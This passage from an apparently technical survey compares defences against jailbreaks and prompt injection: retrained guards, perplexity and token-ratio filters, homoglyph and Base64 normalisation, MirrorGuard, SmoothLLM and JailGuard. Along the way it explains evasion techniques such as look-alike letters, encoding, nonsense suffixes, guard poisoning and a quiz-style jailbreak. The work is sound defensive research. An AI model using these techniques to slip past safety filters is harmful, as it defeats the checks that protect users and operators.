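Before *JailbreaksOverTime*, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) proposed repairing a guard soon after an attack appears by training it on many generated variants of a few observed jailbreaks. A language model summarises the strategy of an observed jailbreak, then writes new prompts that apply it to other requests. The researchers had the model attempt 1,000 prompts for each strategy, then trained Llama Guard 2 on the results together with harmless prompts. Anthropic, by contrast, makes most of the altered prompts for its Constitutional Classifiers before release, without waiting for a particular attack.

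Peng and colleagues tested six strategies against three target models. With one observed example of each strategy, the retrained guard cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on variations it had not encountered. They adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. Much of the reduction came from training on generated prompts similar to the observed examples. Average attack success was 12% when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated prompts.

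These results cover 2024 models and variations that the researchers chose themselves. The approach also depends on noticing a jailbreak before many people misuse it. Peng and colleagues say it suits cases where each failure does little harm, but may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious damage.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic has since adopted the idea in its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of stricter protections against misuse. They also show that attackers can corrupt such an update process through the examples it learns from.

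*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for a commercial guard from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Staff confirm that the guard has missed a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then generate roughly 4,000 harmful and harmless texts. If the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless texts cover it too, for example by discouraging people from gambling, which keeps the guard from blocking the whole topic. The system keeps every text that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, along with some easier ones. It then trains a new guard on these texts and the examples from earlier rounds.

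An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. On one form of political misinformation, the guard's F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.99. These are the company's own figures, mostly from its own traffic, but the guard also scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on three sets of attacks reproduced from published research. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step to make it harder for attackers to poison the training data.

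### Whether fixed classifiers can keep up

A frozen classifier falls behind as attacks change, but retraining can teach it the new ones. Piet and colleagues repeated their test with TinyLlama, a model about a third the size of their main one. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 93.5% of jailbreaks when frozen, 94.6% after training on its own labels and 99.7% after training on true labels. Even the small model had enough capacity to learn the new attacks, but the quality of its own labels limited how much it improved.

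Yang and colleagues found the same with Llama Guard, which had missed most of their disguised prompts. When they trained it on new attacks, it reached its best recall after a median of four update steps. AdaptiveGuard, their much smaller guard designed for frequent updates, needed two. Sangfor's guard learned new harmful subjects as well as new disguises, so a developer can still add a category to a classifier that has fixed ones.

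Updating a guard can take little computation. Sangfor's main training stage takes about six hours on eight graphics processors, though two of the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed about eight more hours. It is harder to get correct examples of an attack that the guard has missed. AdaptiveGuard begins an update only when a prompt looks unusual. In Sangfor's tests, two kinds of misinformation in ordinary wording never triggered an update, and AdaptiveGuard's F1 on one of them was 0.19.

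Even a known attack can be hard to turn into training data. Sangfor's system failed to resolve only one threat, which used a language with little text available for training AI models. The models that wrote the training examples were weak in such languages, and the company's staff took over after two failed attempts.

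## Finding signs of disguise in the text itself: perplexity and normalisation

A trained classifier can miss a new disguise until its developers collect examples of it. Some detectors don't need them. They measure how unusual a prompt's text is, or undo common alterations and classify the result.

### Perplexity

A language model estimates the probability of each token from the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how improbable a whole text is according to the model. For a text of *n* tokens,

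log perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>), summed over *i* = 1 to *n*.

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity, and random strings have high perplexity.

In 2023, researchers were concerned about jailbreaks generated by optimisation programs, which usually contained a string of nonsense. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two filters against them. The whole-prompt filter flags a prompt if the log perplexity of the entire text exceeds a threshold. The windowed filter divides the text into short stretches and flags the prompt if any stretch is too improbable.

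Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a late parcel, using 40 ordinary tokens and a tracking number of ten tokens. The average value of −log *p* is 3 for the ordinary tokens and 9 for the tracking number, and the threshold is 5. The average for the whole prompt is

(40 × 3 + 10 × 9) ÷ 50 = 4.2,

so the whole-prompt filter passes it. A ten-token window that covers the tracking number scores 9, so the windowed filter flags it. Fixed windows might split the number in half and score only 6 each. A sliding window moves along one token at a time, so at some point it covers the whole number. In this case the windowed filter has found the improbable stretch correctly and raised a false alarm.

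Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest value in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Both filters caught nearly all the nonsense-string attacks, but adaptive attacks passed the whole-prompt filter much more often than the windowed one. The windowed filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 16% with one of the five models used to calculate perplexity. Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed" and suggested checking flagged prompts further instead of discarding them. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas also found in 2023 that perplexity alone could produce many false positives.

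### A threshold that flagged almost everything

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JailGuard*, compared a windowed perplexity filter with their own method, which tests altered copies of a prompt. The filter caught 99.43% of 4,000 attacks but let through only 5.77% of 6,000 harmless prompts. It therefore flagged about 3,977 attacks and 5,654 harmless prompts, a precision of 41.3%, compared with 40% if it had flagged every prompt.

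The threshold explains this result. Zhang and colleagues followed the rule from Jain and colleagues, using windows of ten tokens and setting the threshold at the highest value from AdvBench, 1.51. Even if this number is a logarithm, it corresponds to a perplexity of only about 4.5. Little ordinary writing is predictable enough to pass, because in every window the model would have to be choosing among only four or five likely tokens on average.

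Long prompts are especially likely to fail, because a prompt fails if even one window exceeds the threshold. If each window had a 95% chance of staying below the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt with 20 windows would pass only 36% of the time.

The rule also sets the threshold without using any harmless prompts, so the operator can't control the false positive rate. That rate was about 9% on the harmless prompts Jain and colleagues used and 94% on the different set Zhang and colleagues used. An operator could instead set the threshold so that only 1% of a sample of harmless traffic exceeds it, but recall would probably fall well below 99%.

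A perplexity filter can also miss attacks that are fluently worded. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one on 3,000 records of such attacks. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. If attacks and harmless prompts have similar perplexity, changing the threshold changes how many prompts the filter flags but does little to separate the two groups.

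### Counting characters per token

For encoded text, the average number of characters per token is a simpler measure and works better. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, gives common strings their own tokens. Encoded text contains few common strings, so the tokeniser splits it into more, shorter tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this effect to find encoded prompts. In its example, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in a simple letter-shifting cipher has the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The paper's threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92 characters per token.

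Zychlinski and Kainan encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways and tested the measure with four tokenisers. It separated encoded from ordinary prompts with 99.1% to 99.9% accuracy, while perplexity alone did not separate them clearly. They chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, but a single number fitted to about 120,000 texts is unlikely to be badly overfitted. The method adds almost no computation, because the system has to tokenise the prompt anyway. It works on pieces as short as about three tokens, so a sliding window can find a coded phrase inside an ordinary message.

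However, this test labels prompts by encoding and not by harm, so an encoded cake recipe counts as a correct detection.

Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the threshold does not separate them well from encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add a second tokeniser, from the older model GPT-2, and calculate

ratio = total length of the tokens when decoded separately ÷ length of the text.

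The ratio is 1 for text in Latin letters. It is higher for Chinese, because GPT-2's tokeniser usually splits each character into several pieces. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, which gives a ratio of at least 2. The system can use this higher ratio to treat such text as a foreign language instead of a code. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

### Replacing look-alike letters

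Normalisation converts different ways of writing the same text into a standard form. A guard can normalise a prompt before a word filter or classifier checks it.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, often gives different numbers to characters that look the same. *Data interference* (2025) discusses these look-alikes, known as homoglyphs, as a source of errors in language research. They also cause errors in filters. If the library from the earlier example blocks prompts that contain the word "finale", someone could get past the filter by typing the word with a Cyrillic "а".

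| Stage | Word | Number of the fourth character | Match with "finale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | finale | U+0061 (Latin) | Yes |
| Altered spelling | finаle | U+0430 (Cyrillic) | No |
| After replacing look-alikes | finale | U+0061 (Latin) | Yes |

A person reads the same word in every row, but the filter compares character numbers and finds no match in the second.

Unicode's normalisation forms don't solve this problem. One form, NFKC, replaces variants of a character, such as extra-wide letters, with the usual version. But look-alike Latin and Cyrillic letters are separate characters, so NFKC leaves them unchanged. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike attacks on a detector of machine-written text succeeded 41% of the time both before and after NFKC. The remedy was a separate table of look-alikes.

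The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides such a table and a procedure for comparing strings. For ordinary left-to-right text, the procedure has four steps.

1. Separate accented letters into letters and accents.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with the standard representative of its look-alike group.
4. Repeat the first step.

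The result is called a skeleton. Two strings count as confusable if they have the same skeleton. A word filter should therefore compare the skeleton of each word in a prompt with the skeleton of each blocked word.

Skeletons are less suitable as cleaned-up text for a classifier, because the table also changes ordinary characters. For example, it turns the digit 1 into a lower-case L, so "1 egg" becomes "l egg". The Unicode Consortium says that skeletons are not meant for display.

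*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) shows how normalisation affects detectors of machine-written text. The full Unicode table replaced 98.0% of the substituted characters, while a selected table of 47 pairs replaced only 61.8%. But the full table did not restore the detectors' performance, and it raised false alarms on unaltered human writing for four of the nine detectors. The smaller table restored most of the performance and raised none of these false alarms, probably because the full table also changed ordinary characters.

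The order of the steps can also matter, because the Unicode table and NFKC convert 31 characters differently, as the blogger paultendo reports in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

Removing invisible characters is usually safe in English. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, doing so restored 97% of the altered documents exactly and cut one detector's false positive rate from 98.5% to 1.0%. In some languages, however, these characters affect meaning. The Unicode Consortium cites a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character and "names of" without it.

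Normalising a classifier's training data can also do harm. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of machine-written text, found that this removed altered examples the classifier could have learned from. The study recommends training on the original text and normalising only the text that the finished classifier receives. This is consistent with Anthropic's practice of adding altered copies to the training set.

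### Decoding before classification

Encodings need a different kind of normalisation. Base64, for example, is a standard way to write data using 64 common characters, and email programs use it for attachments. It turns "finale" into "ZmluYWxl", which has no obvious connection with the original word.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that looks for Base64, decodes it and marks the result as decoded before classifying the prompt. Without this step, encoded prompts resemble harmless ones in the numerical representation that its classifier uses. *DecipherGuard* (2025) also reverses encodings before a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard classifies the text.

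A decoder can mistake ordinary text for encoded text. For example, the word "cake" contains only valid Base64 characters, but decoding it produces nonsense. Reflex-Guard leaves the decision to the classifier because legitimate prompts can contain the same patterns as disguised ones.

Someone may also encode a text more than once. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on AI payment systems, proposes repeating the decoding steps until the text stops changing, and scanning the result after each step. The study did not test this proposal.

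### MirrorGuard's comparison with a safe prompt

Perplexity filters apply the same threshold to every prompt. *MirrorGuard* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each prompt with harmless generated prompts of similar length and grammar, called mirrors. For "He makes a cake", it asks a language model to write one to five words in the order pronoun, verb, determiner, noun, such as "She reads a book". Another model, GPT-4o, rejects mirrors with the wrong length or grammar, or a negative tone.

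The guard then measures how the target model processes the prompt and its mirrors. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the processing of another. The attention entropy of token *i* is

*H<sub>i</sub>* = −Σ *a<sub>ij</sub>* log *a<sub>ij</sub>*, summed over *j*,

where *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the average weight on token *j* when the model processes token *i*. Entropy is high when the weights are spread evenly over many tokens. For a prompt *p* and mirrors *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, the relative input uncertainty is

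RIU = |*H*(*m*<sub>1</sub>) − *H*(*m*<sub>2</sub>)| ÷ |*H*(*p*) − *H*(*m*<sub>1</sub>)|.

Suppose the mirrors have entropies of 2.0 and 2.1. A prompt with an entropy of 1.9 has an RIU of 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1, and one with an entropy of 2.5 has an RIU of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The guard flags prompts whose RIU falls below a threshold close to 1.

On four open models, Pu and colleagues found values near 1 for pairs of mirrors and much lower values for jailbreaks. The only harmless texts here were the mirrors, so the result doesn't show how the measure treats harmless prompts from real users. The ratio can also be unstable. If the second mirror in the example had an entropy of 2.02, the prompt at 1.9 would have an RIU of 0.2 and the guard would flag it. A mirror also cannot have a negative tone, so a harmless question about a funeral may differ from its mirrors only because it is sad.

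*MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, acknowledges that relying on this difference alone could reject harmless prompts. The guard therefore simplifies a flagged prompt or asks the target model further questions about it, and repeats the measurement until the RIU is high enough. This makes a false alarm less harmful to the user but takes more computation. The guard also needs access to the target model's attention weights.

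### Oddity and harm

Measures of oddity are useful only where unusual form and harmful purpose occur together. The two can also occur separately.

| | Ordinary form | Unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless purpose | A recipe request | Code, a tracking number, a misspelt question |
| Harmful purpose | A fluent paraphrase of a forbidden request | An encoded forbidden request |

A perplexity filter tends to flag improbable text, while an operator usually wants to block harmful prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report from Google, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. Text in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data can also look improbable, which puts speakers of that language at greater risk of false alarms.

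Changing the threshold cannot fix a detector that measures the wrong property. The detector of machine-written text in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* seemed to respond mainly to formal style. At its default threshold, it labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written. A much stricter threshold eliminated these errors but reduced recall from 98.5% to 1.2%.

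### Flagging a disguise or removing it

Suppose a bilingual user asks when the library opens and types one Cyrillic letter by mistake. A guard that blocks mixed alphabets refuses the question. If the guard instead replaces the letter with its Latin equivalent, the classifier receives an ordinary question and can pass it. The same replacement makes a disguised harmful request easier to recognise. When a guard can reliably reverse an alteration, doing so can reduce both wrongful refusals and missed harmful requests.

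Removal fails if the guard doesn't recognise the alteration, and it can destroy meaning, as in the Persian example. Jain and colleagues tested a more general method in which a language model paraphrases the whole prompt. This needs no table of alterations, but it can make the target model's answers worse. They suggest paraphrasing only prompts that a detector has flagged, so that a false alarm leads to a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

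A guard can also keep the original text and classify a normalised copy. *Institutional Books* (2026) takes a similar approach to digitised books, using heavily normalised text only to find duplicate passages and never showing it to readers. In a guardrail, this preserves the user's wording, but a disguised prompt that the classifier misses reaches the target model unchanged.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that checks four versions of each input, including the original, against 93 patterns. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original with the normalised text, recording what normalisation removed and raising an alert if it removed invisible characters. An operator can then match the response to the evidence. For example, the system in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based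 Chatbots* (2026) passes an input with a warning, replaces the suspicious part or blocks the input, depending on its level of confidence. Cygnal, a commercial guard, reports signs of disguise separately from rule violations.

A fluent paraphrase contains no odd characters to flag or replace, so a guard can catch it only by judging the meaning of the request or examining how the target model responds.

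## Altering a prompt and comparing the answers: JailGuard

SmoothLLM and JailGuard both send the target model several altered copies of a prompt and examine its answers. Both assume that small changes stop an attack from working, while a harmless request still works. For example, the quiz request that gets the library's chatbot to reveal a novel's ending works only while its wording hides what the reader wants, so a small change may make the chatbot refuse again.

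Zhang and colleagues, who developed JailGuard, attribute this fragility to how attackers make their prompts. Some run a long automated search for a text that works, and others build an elaborate template. Either way, the attack usually depends on the prompt's exact wording.

The guard misses attacks that still work after the changes, and it raises a false alarm when the changes lead to different answers to a harmless request. How often each error happens depends on the target model and on how strongly the guard alters the text.

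### SmoothLLM counts refusals

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) describe their guard as the first algorithm designed to reduce jailbreaks. They began with attacks that end in a string of nonsense characters found by an optimisation program. These attacks succeeded 98% of the time on the open model Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama 2. When they randomly changed 10% of the characters in the string, the success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of change.

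SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt because it cannot identify which part, if any, is the attack string. It works in four steps.

1. It makes several copies of the prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, replace scattered characters or replace one continuous stretch.
2. The target model answers every copy.
3. A checker sorts the answers into refusals and non-refusals, for example by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry".
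4. If more than half of the answers are non-refusals, the user receives one of them, chosen at random. Otherwise the user receives one of the refusals.

The benefit of voting depends on *α*, the probability that a single altered copy fails as an attack. If the copies fail independently, the vote over *N* copies stops the attack with probability

*P* = Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α<sup>t</sup>* (1 − *α*)<sup>*N*−*t*</sup>, summed over *t* from *N*/2, rounded up, to *N*,

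where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and an *α* of 0.8, the vote stops 99.4% of attacks. With an *α* of 0.3 it stops only 15%, which is worse than the 51% it would stop with two copies. Voting makes the likelier outcome nearly certain, so extra copies help against fragile attacks and hurt against sturdy ones.

To calculate *α*, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails once a certain number of characters in its nonsense string have changed. They call this a simplifying assumption, and it doesn't apply to fluent jailbreaks, which contain no such string.

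In the experiments, SmoothLLM likewise worked better against nonsense-string attacks than against fluent jailbreaks. With more than six copies and scattered replacements, the success rate of the nonsense-string attacks fell below 1% on both models. Even two copies cut it from 52% to about 3% on Llama 2. Against fluent jailbreaks written by another language model, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Across four models, it reduced the success of the fluent attacks by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

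The user also gets worse answers, because the model responds to a damaged copy of the question. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed.

Changing characters leaves most of a fluent prompt's wording intact. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore uses rewrites that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases. In its tests on three models and three kinds of attack, these rewrites balanced protection and answer quality better than the other defences.

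Rewriting the prompt doesn't help if the guard still looks only for refusals. For example, the summarising bot prints "Injected" because of an instruction hidden in the text, but it writes an ordinary summary if a variant disables that instruction. The two answers have almost nothing in common, yet the guard detects nothing because neither is a refusal.

### JailGuard compares the answers with one another

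JailGuard uses that difference by flagging a prompt when the answers to its variants disagree, whatever the answers contain. It can therefore detect both jailbreaks and prompt injections. For a text prompt, the procedure has seven steps.

1. Mutators produce eight variants of the prompt.
2. The target model answers each variant.
3. JailGuard converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It looks up a vector for every word in a standard language-processing library, spaCy, and takes the average.
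4. It calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, which is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and lower if they diverge. The results form a table with eight rows and eight columns.
5. It divides each row by its sum, so that the row adds up to 1.
6. It calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another, between every two rows.
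7. It flags the prompt if any of these values is 0.02 or more.

If *S<sub>ik</sub>* is the similarity between answers *i* and *k*, the rescaled row for answer *i* is

*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*k*) = *S<sub>ik</sub>* ÷ Σ *S<sub>im</sub>*, summed over all answers *m*,

and the divergence from row *i* to row *j* is

*D*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*k*) log(*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*k*) ÷ *Q<sub>j</sub>*(*k*)), summed over all answers *k*.

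Here log is the natural logarithm. Each row describes how one answer relates to all the others. Two answers with the same content have nearly identical rows, so their divergence is close to 0. An answer that differs from the rest has a different row.

The changes may also break an attack in every variant. The target model then gives eight similar refusals, and the divergence is low. JailGuard therefore has a separate rule that flags any prompt whose answers all contain a refusal phrase, regardless of the divergence. The phrases include "I apologize", so the rule would also flag a request for a letter of apology if every draft contained those words.

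### An example with three answers

Suppose JailGuard makes only three variants of the library quiz request. The chatbot answers the first two with a quiz that names the culprit, and refuses the third. The two quizzes have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.60 to the refusal.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities of answer 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 2.55 |
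| The same row, rescaled | 0.392 | 0.373 | 0.235 | 1 |
| Similarities of answer 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| The same row, rescaled | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.455 | 1 |

The divergence from the first answer's row to the third's is

0.392 log(0.392 ÷ 0.273) + 0.373 log(0.373 ÷ 0.273) + 0.235 log(0.235 ÷ 0.455) ≈ 0.10.

This is five times the threshold, so JailGuard flags the prompt. If the reader asks about opening hours and all three answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, the divergence is about 0.001 and the prompt passes.

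Even a small divergence can cross the threshold. In the first case, JailGuard would still flag the prompt if the refusal had a similarity of 0.80 to the quizzes. One unusual answer among eight is also enough. If seven answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another and the eighth has a similarity of 0.60 to each of them, the largest divergence is about 0.06. SmoothLLM would pass the same prompt because seven of the eight answers are not refusals. Zhang and colleagues describe a real case in which only one of SmoothLLM's eight altered copies drew a refusal and the attack got through.

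Comparing the answers matters more than the exact formula used to do it. Zhang and colleagues tested a sample of 1,000 prompts using a simpler measure, the mean squared difference between rows, in place of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Average accuracy across the individual mutators fell only from 80.4% to 78.2%.

### Choosing the alterations

A mutator must change a prompt enough to break an attack, but not so much that it alters the answers to harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues built eight mutators for text. Some insert, replace or delete characters at random. Others replace words with synonyms, or translate the whole prompt into a random language and back.

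Random insertion adds the string "[Mask]" after each character with a probability of 0.5%, or about five times per 1,000 characters. These insertions often miss the parts that make a long attack work. Zhang and colleagues noticed that long jailbreaks tend to repeat themselves, for example by naming a fictional character in many sentences, so they designed two targeted mutators that concentrate on such passages.

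A targeted mutator counts how often each word occurs in the prompt. It scores each sentence by adding up the counts of its words and selects the three highest-scoring sentences. The probability of a change is five times as high in these sentences as elsewhere. Suppose the quiz request describes an imaginary quiz host at length and repeats the host's name throughout. A 200-character sentence about the host would receive about five insertions instead of one, and the question about the last chapter might receive none.

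Targeting raised the recall of the insertion mutator from 70.2% to 79.2%, while its false positive rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.6%. The method depends on repetition being rarer in harmless prompts than in attacks. It would also apply the stronger changes to a contract that names its parties in every clause.

Different mutators suit different attacks. Replacing words with synonyms worked best against simple prompt injections but did badly against jailbreak templates. Translation caught about 90% of the templates, but it also often changed the meaning of harmless prompts. JailGuard therefore draws a mutator at random from a set of three for each variant. Zhang and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose the set and the probability of drawing each mutator.

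| Mutator | Share of variants | Recall when used alone | False positive rate when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting punctuation | 24% | 65.7% | 8.1% |
| Targeted insertion | 52% | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| Translating and translating back | 24% | 83.4% | 20.7% |
| Mix of all three | 100% | 86.1% | 13.8% |

The mix of three mutators caught more attacks than any one of them alone, and its false positive rate lay between theirs. But mixing can also make the guard flag a harmless prompt, because the model may give one consistent answer after changes in punctuation and another after translation. Most of the mix's errors were on prompts that at least one of the three mutators would have judged correctly alone. If JailGuard had always picked the right mutator for each prompt, its accuracy would have been 95.9%.

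### Results on GPT-3.5

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on the same 4,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts as the perplexity filter, with GPT-3.5 as the target model. Half of the attacks were jailbreaks and half were prompt injections. The researchers kept only attacks that had succeeded against GPT-3.5 without a guard, so recall is the share of working attacks that JailGuard catches. The harmless prompts came from collections used to train language models to follow instructions.

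JailGuard flagged 86.10% of the attacks and passed 86.17% of the harmless prompts, an accuracy of 86.14%. The best earlier method, the version of SmoothLLM that replaces scattered characters, reached 74.33% accuracy and caught 45.0% of the attacks. Another baseline was to ask GPT-3.5 directly whether each prompt was an attack. It caught 87.8% of the attacks, slightly more than JailGuard, but flagged 37.6% of the harmless prompts.

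SmoothLLM's recall was low partly because half of the attacks were injections that rarely lead to refusals. Zhang and colleagues also combined parts of the two guards, which separates the effect of the mutators from the effect of comparing answers. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy and recall they report.

| Source of the variants | Basis of the verdict | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
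|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard's mix | Divergence between answers | 86.1% | 13.8% | 86.1% |
| JailGuard's mix | Vote over refusals | 41.8% | 4.8% | 73.8% |
| SmoothLLM's replacements | Divergence between answers | 84.5% | 35.8% | 72.3% |
| SmoothLLM's replacements | Vote over refusals | 45.0% | 6.1% | 74.3% |

Recall roughly doubles with either JailGuard's or SmoothLLM's variants, and nearly all of that gain comes from comparing answers. JailGuard's milder mutators mainly help by limiting false alarms. SmoothLLM's replacements change 10% of the characters, which garbles many harmless prompts enough to change the answer.

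The accuracy figures also depend on a test set in which 40% of the prompts are attacks. If attacks made up 1% of the traffic, JailGuard's precision would be

(0.01 × 0.861) ÷ (0.01 × 0.861 + 0.99 × 0.138) ≈ 6%,

or about 16 false alarms for each true one. SmoothLLM's precision would be about 7%. Its accuracy would be 93%, compared with 86% for JailGuard, so the ranking by accuracy would reverse. JailGuard catches almost twice as many attacks but refuses more than twice as many harmless prompts. An operator would have to decide whether that exchange is worthwhile, and for an ordinary chat service the refusal of one harmless prompt in seven is probably too many.

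Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mix of mutators on 70% of the dataset, then reported results on all of it, so most of the prompts they scored had also been used to tune the guard. The effect on the scores may be small because there were so few settings to fit, but the test gives little information about kinds of attack missing from the dataset. Zhang and colleagues warn that performance may not hold up on them. In their small adaptive test, 200 attacks designed to mislead specific mutators reduced the share those mutators caught by up to six percentage points.

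### The number of variants and the cost

With more variants, an attack is more likely to fail on at least one and be detected. On a sample of 1,000 text prompts, JailGuard's recall rose from 66.25% with two variants to 100% with 32. For most mutators, however, accuracy peaked between six and 14 variants and then declined, because harmless prompts were also more likely to produce an unusual answer.

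A single disagreement triggers the flag, so the false positive rate can rise quickly as variants are added. If each variant of a harmless prompt had a 2% chance of getting a clearly different answer, independently of the others, JailGuard would flag 15% of harmless prompts with eight variants and 48% with 32. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about which pole Antarctica is at. Most variants got the same short answer, but with enough variants, one got a longer comparison of the two polar regions, and the divergence reached 0.11.

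With eight variants, JailGuard uses 3,600 to 4,000 tokens to check a prompt, which cost about one cent at the GPT-3.5 prices of the time. Checking 100,000 prompts at those prices would cost about $1,000 and require 800,000 extra answers. The check takes one to two seconds if the target model processes all eight variants at once, but this needs more memory, 25% more in a simulation with MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts images. Zhang and colleagues suggest four to six variants when resources are short. Wang and colleagues expect delays with all guards of this kind.

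Robey and colleagues justify the extra queries SmoothLLM makes by comparing them with the number the attack needs. The optimisation program needs about 256,000 queries to find one nonsense string, while SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to stop it. This comparison leaves out harmless traffic, because the operator has to run the extra queries on every prompt that any user sends, while the attacker runs the search only once for each string.

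An operator could spend less by running JailGuard only on prompts that a cheaper check flags as suspicious, as in Anthropic's cascade. Suppose 1% of prompts are attacks, and the first check flags 90% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless prompts. JailGuard would examine about 6% of the traffic, and the model would generate about half an extra answer per prompt on average instead of eight. If the two checks made independent errors, precision would rise from 6% to about 53%, while overall recall would fall to 77%. Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination. The errors might well overlap, because a harmless prompt that sounds alarming can trigger the first check and also lead the model to refuse some of JailGuard's variants.

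### Harmless requests with many good answers

The second half of the premise fails for requests that have no single correct answer. When asked for group chat names, for example, the target model may suggest different ones every time, even if the wording stays the same. Zhang and colleagues identify such requests as the main cause of JailGuard's false alarms. If three lists of names have a similarity of 0.60 to one another, the divergence is about 0.09, more than four times the threshold.

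A request for a poem or a story may have the same problem, so the false positive rate depends on what people use the target model for. A service that answers factual questions would probably see fewer false positives than one for creative writing. Zhang and colleagues propose an AI filter that would recognise open-ended requests and exempt them from the test. An attacker could try to make a harmful request look open-ended, so the filter would also need testing against attacks.

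A detector could also send the unaltered prompt several times, and flag it only if the answers to the variants differ from one another more than the answers to the original do. This would separate the effect of the changes from the target model's ordinary variation, but it would require even more answers for each prompt.

### A retest on newer models

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested JailGuard on two models that accept text and images, LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. For prompts with images, JailGuard also rotates, blurs or simplifies the picture and uses a threshold of 0.025. The closest comparison is therefore Zhang and colleagues' original image test, which used 400 attacks and 600 harmless prompts on MiniGPT-4.

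| Target model | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, original test | 88.3% | 20.7% | 82.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.6, retest | 86.0% | 35.3% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, retest | 64.1% | 51.9% | 56.1% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, JailGuard flagged more than half of the harmless prompts and did little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to adjust the settings to their own target model, which might have improved these figures. But a new threshold alone could not have made JailGuard reliable on Qwen2.5-VL, where a random attack had a higher divergence than a random harmless prompt only 44% of the time, compared with 78% on LLaVA. Attacks on Qwen2.5-VL therefore tended to produce less disagreement than harmless prompts, the reverse of JailGuard's premise.

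The study documents three ways the method failed. Some attacks kept working after every alteration, so the harmful answers were similar and JailGuard let the prompt through. In another case, a refusal and a compliant answer shared a long opening, which kept their similarity high. The third failure was a false alarm on a harmless request to read blurred characters in a picture. The target model guessed different characters each time, and a few characters make a large difference in such short answers.

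Rotating pictures also caused false alarms, because rotation may change the answer to a question about a photograph. This problem doesn't affect text prompts, but a similar one occurs when the translation mutator changes the meaning of a request.

Other checks could catch the attacks JailGuard misses. A classifier that judges each answer for harm can flag an attack even when the answers agree. Active monitoring, which keeps a template and swaps the request, is also better suited to a template that works reliably.

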